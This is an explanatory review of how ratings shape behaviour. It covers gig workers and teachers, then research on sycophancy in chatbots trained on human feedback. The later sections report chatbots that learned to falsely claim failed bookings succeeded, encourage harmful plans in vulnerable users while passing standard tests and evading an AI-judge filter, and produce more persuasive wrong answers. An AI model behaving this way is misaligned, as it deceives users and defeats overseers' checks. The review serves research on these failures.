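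It is also unclear whether the extras raise ratings. One new driver in Raval and Dourish's study complained online that his ratings were low although he was friendly and offered mints. A more experienced driver replied that customers don't care about mints, that constant cheerfulness looks fake, and that he should drive safely and follow the map. The experienced driver may have been right, since poor knowledge of the city's routes was the main reason for low ratings in data Uber published. Neither study compared the ratings of drivers who did and didn't give things away.

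Uber doesn't tell drivers which passenger gave which score, so they can't easily find out what passengers liked or disliked. One driver complained that some passengers marked him down for talking too much and others for seeming to ignore them. After Uber cut fares, some drivers on the forums that Rosenblat and Stark studied stopped buying water and snacks for passengers, but they worried that their ratings would fall behind other drivers'.

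Teachers may also take more care because students can complain. A professor with a secure job writes in The New Republic about spending a lot of time justifying grades in case students object. The professor thinks this is partly good, because students should understand the reasons for a grade.

### Pleasing without helping

Drivers also play the passenger's favourite music and avoid any subject that might lead to an argument, even films or sports players. Some put up with insults and racial slurs. Rosenblat and Stark describe such behaviour as emotional labour, the sociologist Arlie Hochschild's term for hiding one's feelings to appear welcoming or soothing to a customer. The passenger may enjoy the ride more, but he doesn't arrive any sooner or more safely.

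Whether a behavior helps customers or only pleases them can depend on what the worker knows. A driver trainer told Raval and Dourish that driving correctly isn't enough, and that drivers should also show confidence in the route without questioning the passenger about it. This reassures the passenger when the driver knows the way, but when the driver doesn't, the passenger loses a chance to correct a mistake.

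Some drivers ask for the rating more directly, by putting up signs or telling passengers that four stars is a failing grade. Quartz reported that a Lyft driver in California posted a guide to the rating scale in his car, with four stars translated as "This driver sucks, fire him slowly". The sign was exaggerated, but it gave passengers some accurate information about how ride-hailing companies use ratings. It didn't improve the ride, though, and it probably added to rating inflation. Uber and the trainers advise drivers to earn five stars without asking for them, and some drivers told Raval and Dourish that asking seemed desperate.

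### Protecting a rating at someone else's expense

Drivers in Raval and Dourish's survey often complained about the "squeeze", when passengers insist on fitting more people into the back seat than the law allows. Drivers who refuse risk a low rating, but if they agree, they risk a heavy fine and the passengers ride in an overcrowded car. Passengers who bring open beer cans into the car create a similar problem. These complaints show that ratings pressure drivers to break safety rules, but not how often drivers give in.

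Drivers can also avoid low ratings by turning passengers away. Some of the drivers Cameron and Rahman studied called passengers before picking them up and cancelled if they sounded unpleasant. One driver cancelled as soon as he received a message saying "I am in a rush", because he expected the passenger to resent him for stopping at a yellow light. He avoided the pressure to drive dangerously, but the passenger had to wait for another car. Such cancellations also keep likely low scores out of a driver's average, so passengers look more satisfied than they otherwise would.

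When a passenger became annoyed, some drivers cancelled the trip just before the destination so that neither could rate the other. The driver lost part of the fare and went without the company's insurance for the rest of the ride. Freelancers also cancelled work to avoid ratings. One expected a bad review from a client, so he cancelled the project after 20 hours of work and gave up his pay. Future clients would never learn that the project had gone badly.

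Freelancers could also bargain over ratings. One told Rahman that he required "a promise of 5 stars and a nice review" before he would start a project. Another bid very low in return for a guaranteed perfect rating, and later clients would see that rating without knowing that the freelancer had offered a low price to get it. In the message records, a freelancer building a computer game waited until his client was happy, then suggested closing the contract and opening a new one for the rest of the work. The client agreed, so one project could earn several ratings.

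In the worst example in the paper, a client hired a freelancer to build an Android app, and the freelancer stopped sending updates. When the client pressed him, he admitted that he had worked for over 20 hours without good results. He offered to refund two hours and to send the source code after the client ended the job. The client told him to keep the code and promised him a bad rating. The freelancer then refunded eight hours. The client, who could still use parts of the work, offered good feedback in exchange for the code, but the freelancer insisted on getting five stars first and sent the code only after he received them.

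A client who had written "I am very unhappy with your services" gave a perfect rating a few messages later. Filippas and colleagues thought guilt was the main reason clients give undeserved high scores, but this client gave the rating in exchange for work that was already partly paid for. Cameron and Rahman don't count how many of the 200 projects included a trade like this, so such trades could be rare.

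### Teachers who lower their standards

Teachers have answered survey questions about these tactics, but their answers are hard to generalise. Only about 7 percent of the people who received the AAUP survey answered it, and those who blamed evaluations for higher grades were giving an opinion, not reporting that they had raised grades themselves. The La Crosse survey is more informative because teachers reported their own behaviour, but it was small and is more than 40 years old.

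*I Need to Get Tenure*, by the law professor Goldman, quotes a more detailed admission from an article by an assistant professor of English. She had deliberately raised the grades she gave to improve her evaluations. She said she still taught with the same rigour and enthusiasm, but no longer held students as accountable as before, because "I need to get tenure". Goldman offers two interpretations. The assistant professor may have been too harsh before, in which case the evaluations moved her toward her university's normal standard, or she may have bent her standards for her own benefit.

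Her account fits Kotchen and Love's model of lenient grading. But she doesn't report whether her students learned less, so we can't tell from it which interpretation is right. Keng's results from Taiwan give some reason to worry.

Some teachers resist the pressure to please students. An anonymous teacher on the blog College Misery (2011) was two years away from starting the tenure process and had evaluations below the department's average. The teacher claimed to know how to raise them but didn't want to "dumb down" the course, and was torn because of needing the job. *Student Ratings Bait Profs Into Lowering Standards*, a 2015 opinion piece from Minding the Campus, claims that many dedicated teachers have left the profession over this pressure and been replaced by colleagues who bake brownies, extend deadlines and give extra credit. Its hostile tone makes it an unreliable guide to what those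 colleagues do. If it is right about the departures, though, surveys of current teachers miss many who refused to adapt.

Teachers may also adapt without realising it. In an account posted by Jerz (2004), a professor describes "unconsciously" trying to be more entertaining when students seem bored, and finding it hard to demand as much from them because tenure requires high evaluations. This professor noticed the change, at least in hindsight, but the lecturer in Stroebe's example could honestly tell a survey that he had never lowered his standards.

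Grade records can show changes that teachers don't notice, but not the reasons for them. According to Salon's *Should I feel guilty for failing my students?* (2011), Ronald McArthur found that students at a two-year college in New Jersey were substantially more likely to get an A from a part-time professor than from a full-time one. He suspected that student evaluations were the cause but said the reasons weren't clear.

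### Workers who don't chase ratings

Many of Cameron's drivers wanted to earn as much as possible per hour, and they did little to charm passengers. One refused to stop at McDonald's because he would earn only 17 cents a minute while waiting and the car would smell of fries. Others put a bag on the front seat to discourage passengers from sitting there. These drivers may have been just as helpful, since a passenger who wants a quick, quiet trip may prefer them to a driver who wants to talk.

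Some drivers try to impress passengers, but fear of being judged can make others less helpful. One wouldn't lift passengers' luggage because a strap might break and the passenger might complain. He had also stopped comforting people who cried in his car, in case they accused him of harassment.

A driver can take both approaches. Cameron quotes one woman who says that her reviews motivate her and that she keeps checking that her rating is still 4.86. Elsewhere the same woman says she wants to get passengers to their destination so that she can get her money and they can get out of her car. The drivers in the study averaged 4.87, well above the level at which a company would remove them, so most could probably skip the extras without losing their place. A driver with a rating close to the minimum might behave differently.

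Freelancers may also stop trying to please when they can't tell what raises their score. Rahman describes such a case in *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (Marxist Sociology Blog, 2021). Nearly all the freelancers on one site had close to five stars, so the site introduced a new score and kept the formula secret. Scores then rose or fell after a project for no reason the freelancers could see, and even the most successful ones couldn't work out how to raise theirs. Some who depended on the site for work and whose scores fell tried to persuade clients to deal with them off the site, which could get their accounts suspended. Those who depended on it less looked for work elsewhere.

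### Comparing workers' tactics with chatbot behaviour

Several of these tactics resemble things a chatbot could do. The table compares what the customer or user receives. It isn't evidence that any chatbot behaves this way.

| Worker's tactic | Effect | Closest chatbot behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Lending a charger or explaining a grade | Helps as well as pleases | A useful answer in a warm tone |
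| Complimenting a passenger | Only pleases | Praise for the user's question |
| Avoiding an argument about films | Only pleases | Going along with the user's taste |
| Grading weak work gently | Can harm the student | Withholding a correction or praising a flawed plan |
| Letting too many passengers into a car | Puts people at risk | Agreeing to an unsafe request |
| Demanding five stars in advance | Misleads later clients | Steering the user toward a good rating |

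The comparison is weakest for tactics that depend on choosing customers. A driver can cancel on an irritable passenger, but a chatbot normally has to answer whoever writes to it. The comparison is closest for gentle grading and withheld corrections. A passenger can see that the car is overcrowded, but a student may not realise that her essay needed more criticism, and a chatbot user may not notice that the answer left out a serious problem with his plan. Both the student and the user might give a high rating as a result.

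## Whether people rate flattering AI answers higher

Ratings can push a chatbot toward flattery only if raters score flattering answers higher. Much of the belief that they do goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a study by a team at Anthropic. The team tested five chatbots, and all of them shifted toward the user's view. When users challenged correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

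The developers had trained all five chatbots on human feedback, so raters' preferences could have made them sycophantic, but the chatbots' sycophancy doesn't prove that raters like it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that three openly documented models were about as sycophantic before any training on preferences as afterwards. Evidence about what raters like therefore has to come from the choices they make.

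### What raters' choices reward

Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's record of which answers crowdworkers found more helpful. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then estimated how much weight each feature had in the crowdworkers' choices:

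$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is +1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if answer B does, and 0 if they have equal amounts. The feature's weight is $\alpha_i$. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in reward split into features a person can name.

The formula correctly predicted 71.3 percent of choices in pairs it had not been fitted to, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the most important features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances of being chosen. No single feature changed those chances by more than about six percentage points, for example from 50 to 56 percent.

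Because each weight is calculated with the other features held equal, raters seem to have favored agreement even between equally truthful answers. But this result depends on GPT-4's labels. If GPT-4 failed to notice that some users were right, part of the apparent preference for agreement was really a preference for accuracy. An average over all conversations also can't show how raters respond when the user is wrong.

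Sharma and colleagues tested that case with 266 misconceptions. For each, they prepared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and an answer that agreed with the mistake. To make each agreeing answer as convincing as they could, they generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

Claude 2's reward model scored an answer that agreed with a user's misconception above a simple correction 95 percent of the time. Because the correction gave no reasons, this could reflect a preference for explanations as much as for agreement. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher in 45 percent of cases.

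The researchers also showed crowdworkers the explained corrections beside the agreeing answers, with five people judging each pair. The crowdworkers mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They weren't users defending their own beliefs, and they weren't allowed to look anything up, so those who chose the wrong answer probably did so because it misled them, not because it flattered them. Letting raters check facts should reduce such errors, but it might do little for people who enjoy hearing that they are right.

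### When the user deserves agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether raters also favour undeserved agreement, using up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. An AI grader identified the user's claims, labelled each with a category such as valid, invalid or contested, and scored the answers from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). After excluding conversations in which the user made no claim, they had 41,783 graded instances.

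Most often, the preferred answer and the alternative were equally agreeable. This happened in 40 percent of comparisons in HH-RLHF, 52 percent in Chatbot Arena and 70 percent in Community Alignment. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5 percent of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment.

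With ties excluded, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59 percent of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 percent of the time in Community Alignment. The 59 percent is close to the 60–40 preference in the earlier worked example of how training amplifies agreement, but that example was about false beliefs, while this figure also includes true claims.

The table gives the gap in percentage points for several kinds of claim.

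| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Raters in all three datasets favoured agreement with valid claims. They differed most over invalid moral claims, which might include a user's belief that it is fair to punish a bad landlord with fake reviews. On these claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators leaned slightly against it. Chatbot Arena's voters also favoured agreement with valid factual claims, by 14.2 points. Without the validity labels, the 23.4 points would look like a stronger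 form of the same preference, although voters were rewarding a mistake in the moral case and mostly rewarding accuracy in the factual one.

The 23.4 figure is uncertain. Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported every category with more than 100 comparisons, and a category with only slightly more than 100 would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

They also flagged answers that agreed when they should have corrected the user, and answers that strongly challenged a valid claim. When only one of the two answers wrongly agreed, people chose it 58 percent of the time in HH-RLHF, 55 percent in Chatbot Arena and 50 percent in Community Alignment. When only one wrongly challenged the user, they chose it 41, 26 and 39 percent of the time, respectively. In Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, people penalised unfair contradiction more than they rewarded unfair agreement. Training on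 such choices could make a chatbot challenge users less often even if raters did not prefer flattery.

The gap also varied with the user's manner. In Chatbot Arena, it was 18.8 points for contested claims when the user sounded defensive or treated the matter as settled, but 6.0 when the user gave mixed signals. When users made an invalid claim but invited criticism, voters favored the less agreeable answer by 3.5 points. Chatbot Arena's voters write their own prompts, so those who invited criticism were probably voting for the kind of answer they had asked for. When the stakes were higher, the gap was larger in Chatbot Arena but smaller in HH-RLHF.

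These results depend on an AI grader, which agreed with the majority of three human judges on 92 percent of 299 test items. But when it and two other AI graders judged which of two answers was more validating, any two of the three gave the same verdict on only 54 to 61 percent of pairs. All three still found a positive overall gap in every dataset, so the direction seems secure. Random grading errors would tend to shrink the gaps, so raters may prefer agreement more strongly than the audit found.

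Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that annotators generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. They add that a dataset full of valid claims could still teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward. They didn't train a model on the data to test this.

### Advice about personal conflicts

Most of the examples from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena involved factual claims, and people may want something different when they ask about their own lives. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of how chatbots protect a user's self-image, analyzed 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. Raters may therefore want comfort without wanting the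 chatbot to accept everything they say.

Answers in existing datasets differ in many ways at once, so an experiment that varies the verdict gives stronger evidence. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, 804 and 801 participants imagined themselves in a conflict from a Reddit forum where readers vote on whether the person posting was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the poster in every case, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Each participant read one AI-written reply, which either approved of the poster's behaviour or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it in eight rounds of live chat with a model that either approved or disapproved of what they had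 done.

In all three experiments, participants rated the quality of the approving replies higher, by 0.46 to 0.90 points on a seven-point scale, or roughly 9 to 15 percent. They also trusted the source's competence and integrity more, and were about 13 percent more willing to return to it with similar questions.

The approving replies also made people less willing to make amends. After the live chat, participants who had received approval felt 25 percent more in the right than the others and were 10 percent less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, where approval made people feel 43 to 62 percent more in the right and 21 to 28 percent less willing to make amends. In letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75 percent of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault,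 compared with 50 percent of those who had received approval. The researchers studied only intentions and letters and didn't follow the relationships themselves.

One of the experiments also varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. This made no significant difference to quality ratings or to willingness to make amends, so the reply's verdict seems to have mattered more than its tone. In another, participants who thought a reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who thought a person had written it, but the reply influenced both groups' judgement equally. Participants often described the approving model as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they probably didn't think they were rewarding flattery.

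The imagined conflicts are better evidence about sycophancy than the live chat, because outside readers had judged the user to be in the wrong. Nobody had established who was at fault in the live chat, so some participants may have behaved well, deserved approval and had little to apologise for.

### Liking approval or disliking criticism

Cheng and colleagues compared approving replies only with disapproving ones, so their participants may have rated the disapproving replies lower without especially liking the approving ones. The researchers say they left out a neutral condition because people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval.

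Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared flattering and challenging versions of an AI with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing with the user. Five hundred people had short conversations with all three, without knowing which was which, and then chose the one they most wanted to continue talking to. Of these, 54.6 percent chose the flattering version, compared with the third expected by chance. These participants were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging version more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

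In a separate experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either the flattering or the neutral version. Those who used the flattering version gave it higher ratings for emotional support and for recognising their strengths, but not significantly higher ones for practical advice and new perspectives. A company that asked only about the advice might therefore have missed the clear advantage for flattery that it would have found by asking which chatbot people wanted to keep using.

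The preference also lasted through a three-week study of 1,364 people, who either discussed personal topics with one of the three versions every other day or were in a control group without an AI. Those with the flattering version consistently found the conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one did. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. Asking people to judge what is "helpful", as HH-RLHF and many other datasets do, evidently doesn't keep their feelings out of the rating.

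Comparison with the neutral version also casts some doubt on how much harm the flattery did. In another experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one flattering conversation about a conflict didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral version did. This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, because blame and willingness to apologise are different outcomes. But in Cheng and colleagues' study, disapproval may have encouraged participants to make amends more than approval discouraged them.

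Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that making a chatbot more flattering than usual did not increase users' approval. They asked 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, one was told to be mildly agreeable, one was told to be strongly agreeable, and one was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful.

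On five-point scales, participants rated the accuracy-first version below the ordinary one by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. They didn't rate either flattering version significantly higher than the ordinary one. The ordinary version was already quite agreeable. In tests where a user stated an opinion and the model had to choose between two positions, it took the user's side 72 to 80 percent of the time. People may like agreement only up to a point, but with only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a modest difference.

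The researchers also tested how each version answered factual questions when a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer 82 percent of the time, the ordinary one 60 percent and the most flattering one 9 percent. Participants discussed matters of opinion and never saw these questions, so they weren't knowingly choosing errors. They may have disliked the disagreement itself or the way the accuracy-first version expressed it. Cheng and colleagues' results make tone a less likely explanation but don't rule it out, because the machine-like replies they tested weren't necessarily blunt.

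Naveed and Fain also looked for an effect on people's work. Another 198 people wrote two emails, got feedback from one of the four versions and revised their drafts. An AI grader's scores for the final emails showed no significant difference in quality. However, the task was simple, and a complaint about the wrong headphones gives a chatbot little opportunity to overlook a serious problem.

### Why the results differ

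Some of the variation between studies is probably noise, because raters don't always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer in only 68 percent of 75 comparisons. If these changes of mind are random, more data will average them out. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) that stress shared by many annotators could push their choices in the same direction, though they have not yet tested this.

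The conversation's topic matters too. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most on moral questions, and Cheng and colleagues found a clear preference for approval in personal conflicts. But topic alone can't explain the difference between datasets, because Community Alignment has the largest share of claims about morals and about users themselves but the smallest gap. Language doesn't explain the difference either, since the gap was only 0.7 points in the English part of Community Alignment.

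Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the instructions may explain the difference between the datasets. Visitors to Chatbot Arena can vote for whichever answer they like, while annotators for Community Alignment, a project about differences in values, may think harder about what a good answer should do. This is plausible, though the datasets also used different people and different answers. Community Alignment's US annotators still favoured agreement with invalid factual claims by 10.1 points, although that figure comes from only 375 comparisons.

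Studies also differ in whether the rater wrote the prompt. The crowdworkers who judged answers to misconceptions for Sharma and colleagues were outsiders, and they mostly chose the corrections, as Shapira and colleagues' conjecture would predict. But crowdworkers for HH-RLHF only played the part of the user, and they chose the more agreeable answer about as often as Chatbot Arena's voters, who had asked their own questions. Cheng and colleagues' participants also favoured approval at least as much in imagined conflicts as in their own. Imagining oneself as the user may be enough to make agreement attractive. None of these studies compared how people who hold a mistaken belief and people who don't judge the same pairs of answers, which would be a direct test.

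## What training on ratings does to a model

Some raters prefer answers that agree with them even when agreement isn't warranted. To find out whether training on their ratings makes a chatbot agree more, researchers can compare the trained model with the original model. Ideally, they would also compare it with a copy of the original trained on something else, because almost any extra training changes a model somewhat.

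### A chatbot trained on simulated thumbs-ups

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users, in four settings where a user might reward something harmful. This is early evidence from small models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters.

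| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot did after training |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs or stealing | Encouraged the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| Help with a booking | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | Claimed success, carried on as if nothing had happened, or talked the user out of the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | The user trying it, since the simulation then gave him a good experience | Left out the risks, which made users much more likely to try it |
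| Political questions | Agreement with the user's opinion | Agreed strongly, even with extreme views |

In each round of training, the simulated users talked to the latest version of the chatbot, and the researchers collected the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. A method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization then made answers like the well-rated ones more likely and answers like the badly rated ones less likely. This method can use individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, whereas a standard reward model needs comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The researchers repeated the process with the updated chatbot until ratings stopped rising. Repetition matters because an answer too rare to have much effect in the first round can become common enough to shape a later one.

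Llama-3-8B-Instruct had been through safety training, and at the start it rarely did anything harmful outside the advice setting, though it tended to agree with users' politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harm, so the results don't show how often real people would. They concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. But nothing except the ratings would have led the chatbot to start claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, so this is good evidence that ratings can undo safety training when they reward the opposite behaviour.

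### Why a few users were enough

Many real users of a therapy chatbot would value an honest answer, so Williams and colleagues repeated that setting with a mixture of users. They called some users "gameable" because a chatbot could win good ratings from them by harmful means. In the background notes, these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the rest were independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even without any mention of gullibility in the notes, so it could evidently use other differences to tell the two groups apart.

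An example with invented numbers shows why so few users can have this effect. Suppose 2 percent of users are gameable, and they give a thumbs-up to encouragement 90 percent of the time and to honest advice 30 percent of the time. For other users, the rates are 10 percent and 80 percent. A chatbot that is honest with everyone gets a thumbs-up in 79.0 percent of conversations, and one that encourages everyone gets 11.6 percent. A chatbot that encourages only the gameable users gets 80.2 percent, because it still gives everyone else the honest advice they prefer.

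Shapira and colleagues' amplification theorem supports the same conclusion because it treats each prompt separately, so ratings from the honest majority can't offset those from the gameable few. A company that tracked only its average rating would see a 1.2-point rise and might consider it an improvement.

A model can target people in this way only if it has clues about who is giving the rating. Users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, but a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer. Training on annotators' ratings can therefore favour tricks that work on annotators in general, but not tricks aimed at one sort of person.

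Standard tests mostly missed the damage. Williams and colleagues gave the trained chatbots sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues' study and a test for toxic language. Scores often hardly changed, even when every user in training had been gameable. When only 2 percent of users had been gameable, the therapy chatbot scored the same as the original model. The researchers had expected the tests to work because the harmful habits carried over to new topics and often to other settings. But general tests rarely contain the signs of a dependent user that trigger the behaviour, so an outside tester who never sees the training conversations could easily judge such a chatbot safe.

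The researchers also had the therapy chatbot write private reasoning before it answered. This reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, although training had never rewarded written reasoning. Such text may not reflect what produced an answer, but a developer who checked it for openly bad intentions would usually have found none.

### Safety data and an AI judge

In one of two attempts to prevent the harm, Williams and colleagues mixed examples of safe behaviour, including human preferences from HH-RLHF, into every round of training. Even when these examples made up 75 percent of the data, the therapy chatbot stayed nearly as harmful. But its scores on the standard tests improved, so a developer relying on them would have believed that the safety data had worked.

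In the other, an AI judge (GPT-4o-mini) read the conversations before training and removed the ones it considered harmful. The researchers tried several versions of this filter, including ones that gave the judge a list of principles, had it score harm from 1 to 5, or used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best.

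When users tried to book trips, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot began to discourage them from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This was harder for the judge to recognise as harmful. A user who rated the chatbot after the travel date would not reward a false confirmation, but might never learn that the chatbot had talked him out of a trip because its booking tool was broken.

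The filter caught most of the openly harmful conversations in the therapy and political settings, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline conversations that the judge let through. Even when a filter removes the worst examples, the remaining answers that come closest to what gameable users want still get the highest ratings.

### Wrong answers that persuade people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on two tasks that people find hard to check. In the reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it. Thirty-five evaluators from Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests.

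The evaluators judged the models before and after RLHF but didn't supply the ratings for training. For the reading task, the reward came from a model trained either on Chatbot Arena votes or on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, the model was rewarded when its program passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly check code with a few simple tests.

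RLHF increased the share of answers that evaluators accepted by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely rose. Evaluators also became worse at spotting mistakes after the training. On reading questions, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 47 to 70 percent with the reward model based on Chatbot Arena, and from 41 to 65 percent with the other reward model. On programming tasks, it rose from 30 to 48 percent.

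Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements, so the wrong answers seem to have persuaded them. After training, the reading model's arguments contained more believable invented evidence and contradicted themselves less often. The wrong programs became harder to read and more often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the reading experiment. The training program cut each story so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions became impossible to answer, and the reward models didn't receive the story at all. As a result, the model couldn't improve its accuracy on those questions, and the reward models could reward only how convincing an argument sounded.

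Chandna and colleagues repeated the version based on Chatbot Arena votes with the full stories and a newer model that could read them, and training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and didn't use human evaluators. They also found that the programming experiment had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design, but the original paper doesn't mention it.

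The correction greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. The human results still matter when a rater can't check an answer, as when someone asks a chatbot about a contract he hasn't read. Training on such ratings can make a wrong answer more persuasive because the ratings don't depend on whether the answer is right. Carroll also co-led the study of simulated users. He and his co-authors accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they question how strong it is when the feedback comes from paid annotators.

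### Training for warmth

People may also reward a pleasant manner, and training a model to be pleasant can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, ranging from Llama-8b to OpenAI's GPT-4o, to sound warmer. According to an earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in the voice of a close, supportive friend without changing the facts. They then used supervised fine-tuning to make each model imitate the rewritten replies.

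The original models gave wrong answers between 4 and 35 percent of the time, depending on the task. The warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, and it grew to 11.9 when the user said he was sad. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the warm versions' error rates were 11 points higher than the originals'.

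To test whether training for any new style would damage the models, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The changes in the cold models' error rates ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on the knowledge test. The warm style therefore seems to have caused most of the errors. Part of the extra agreement is less surprising, because the researchers instructed GPT-4o to validate the user's feelings when it rewrote the conversations in the warm style.

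This experiment didn't involve ratings, so its relevance to them depends on whether raters reward warmth. The evidence is mixed. People preferred emotional validation in the *ELEPHANT* study, but a warm tone made no significant difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. If a company's users do reward warmth, its chatbot could become less accurate even if no user ever preferred a wrong answer.

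### Sycophancy before preference training

The strongest evidence against blaming ratings comes from Yang and colleagues, who tested three families of small models at every major stage of training, which was possible because the developers had published the intermediate versions. They used separate tests for whether a model gives up a correct answer under increasingly forceful objections, sides with an opinion the user has stated, or protects the user's self-image when giving advice. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic responses.

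| Test and model | Pre-trained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer: SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Gives up a correct answer: OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Gives up a correct answer: Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with the user's opinion: SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Sides with the user's opinion: OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
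| Sides with the user's opinion: Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Protects self-image: SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Protects self-image: OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Protects self-image: Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged, so the average change across all nine was about 0.3 points. In every comparison, the score before preference training was at least 92 percent of the score after it. OLMo 3 became much more likely to side with users' opinions during its last stage of training, which rewarded answers that a program could check.

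These results are evidence against the idea that preference training creates most sycophancy. They are weaker evidence against the idea that it contributes at all, partly because some scores had little room to rise. For example, SmolLM3 already sided with the user's opinion 91.8 percent of the time.

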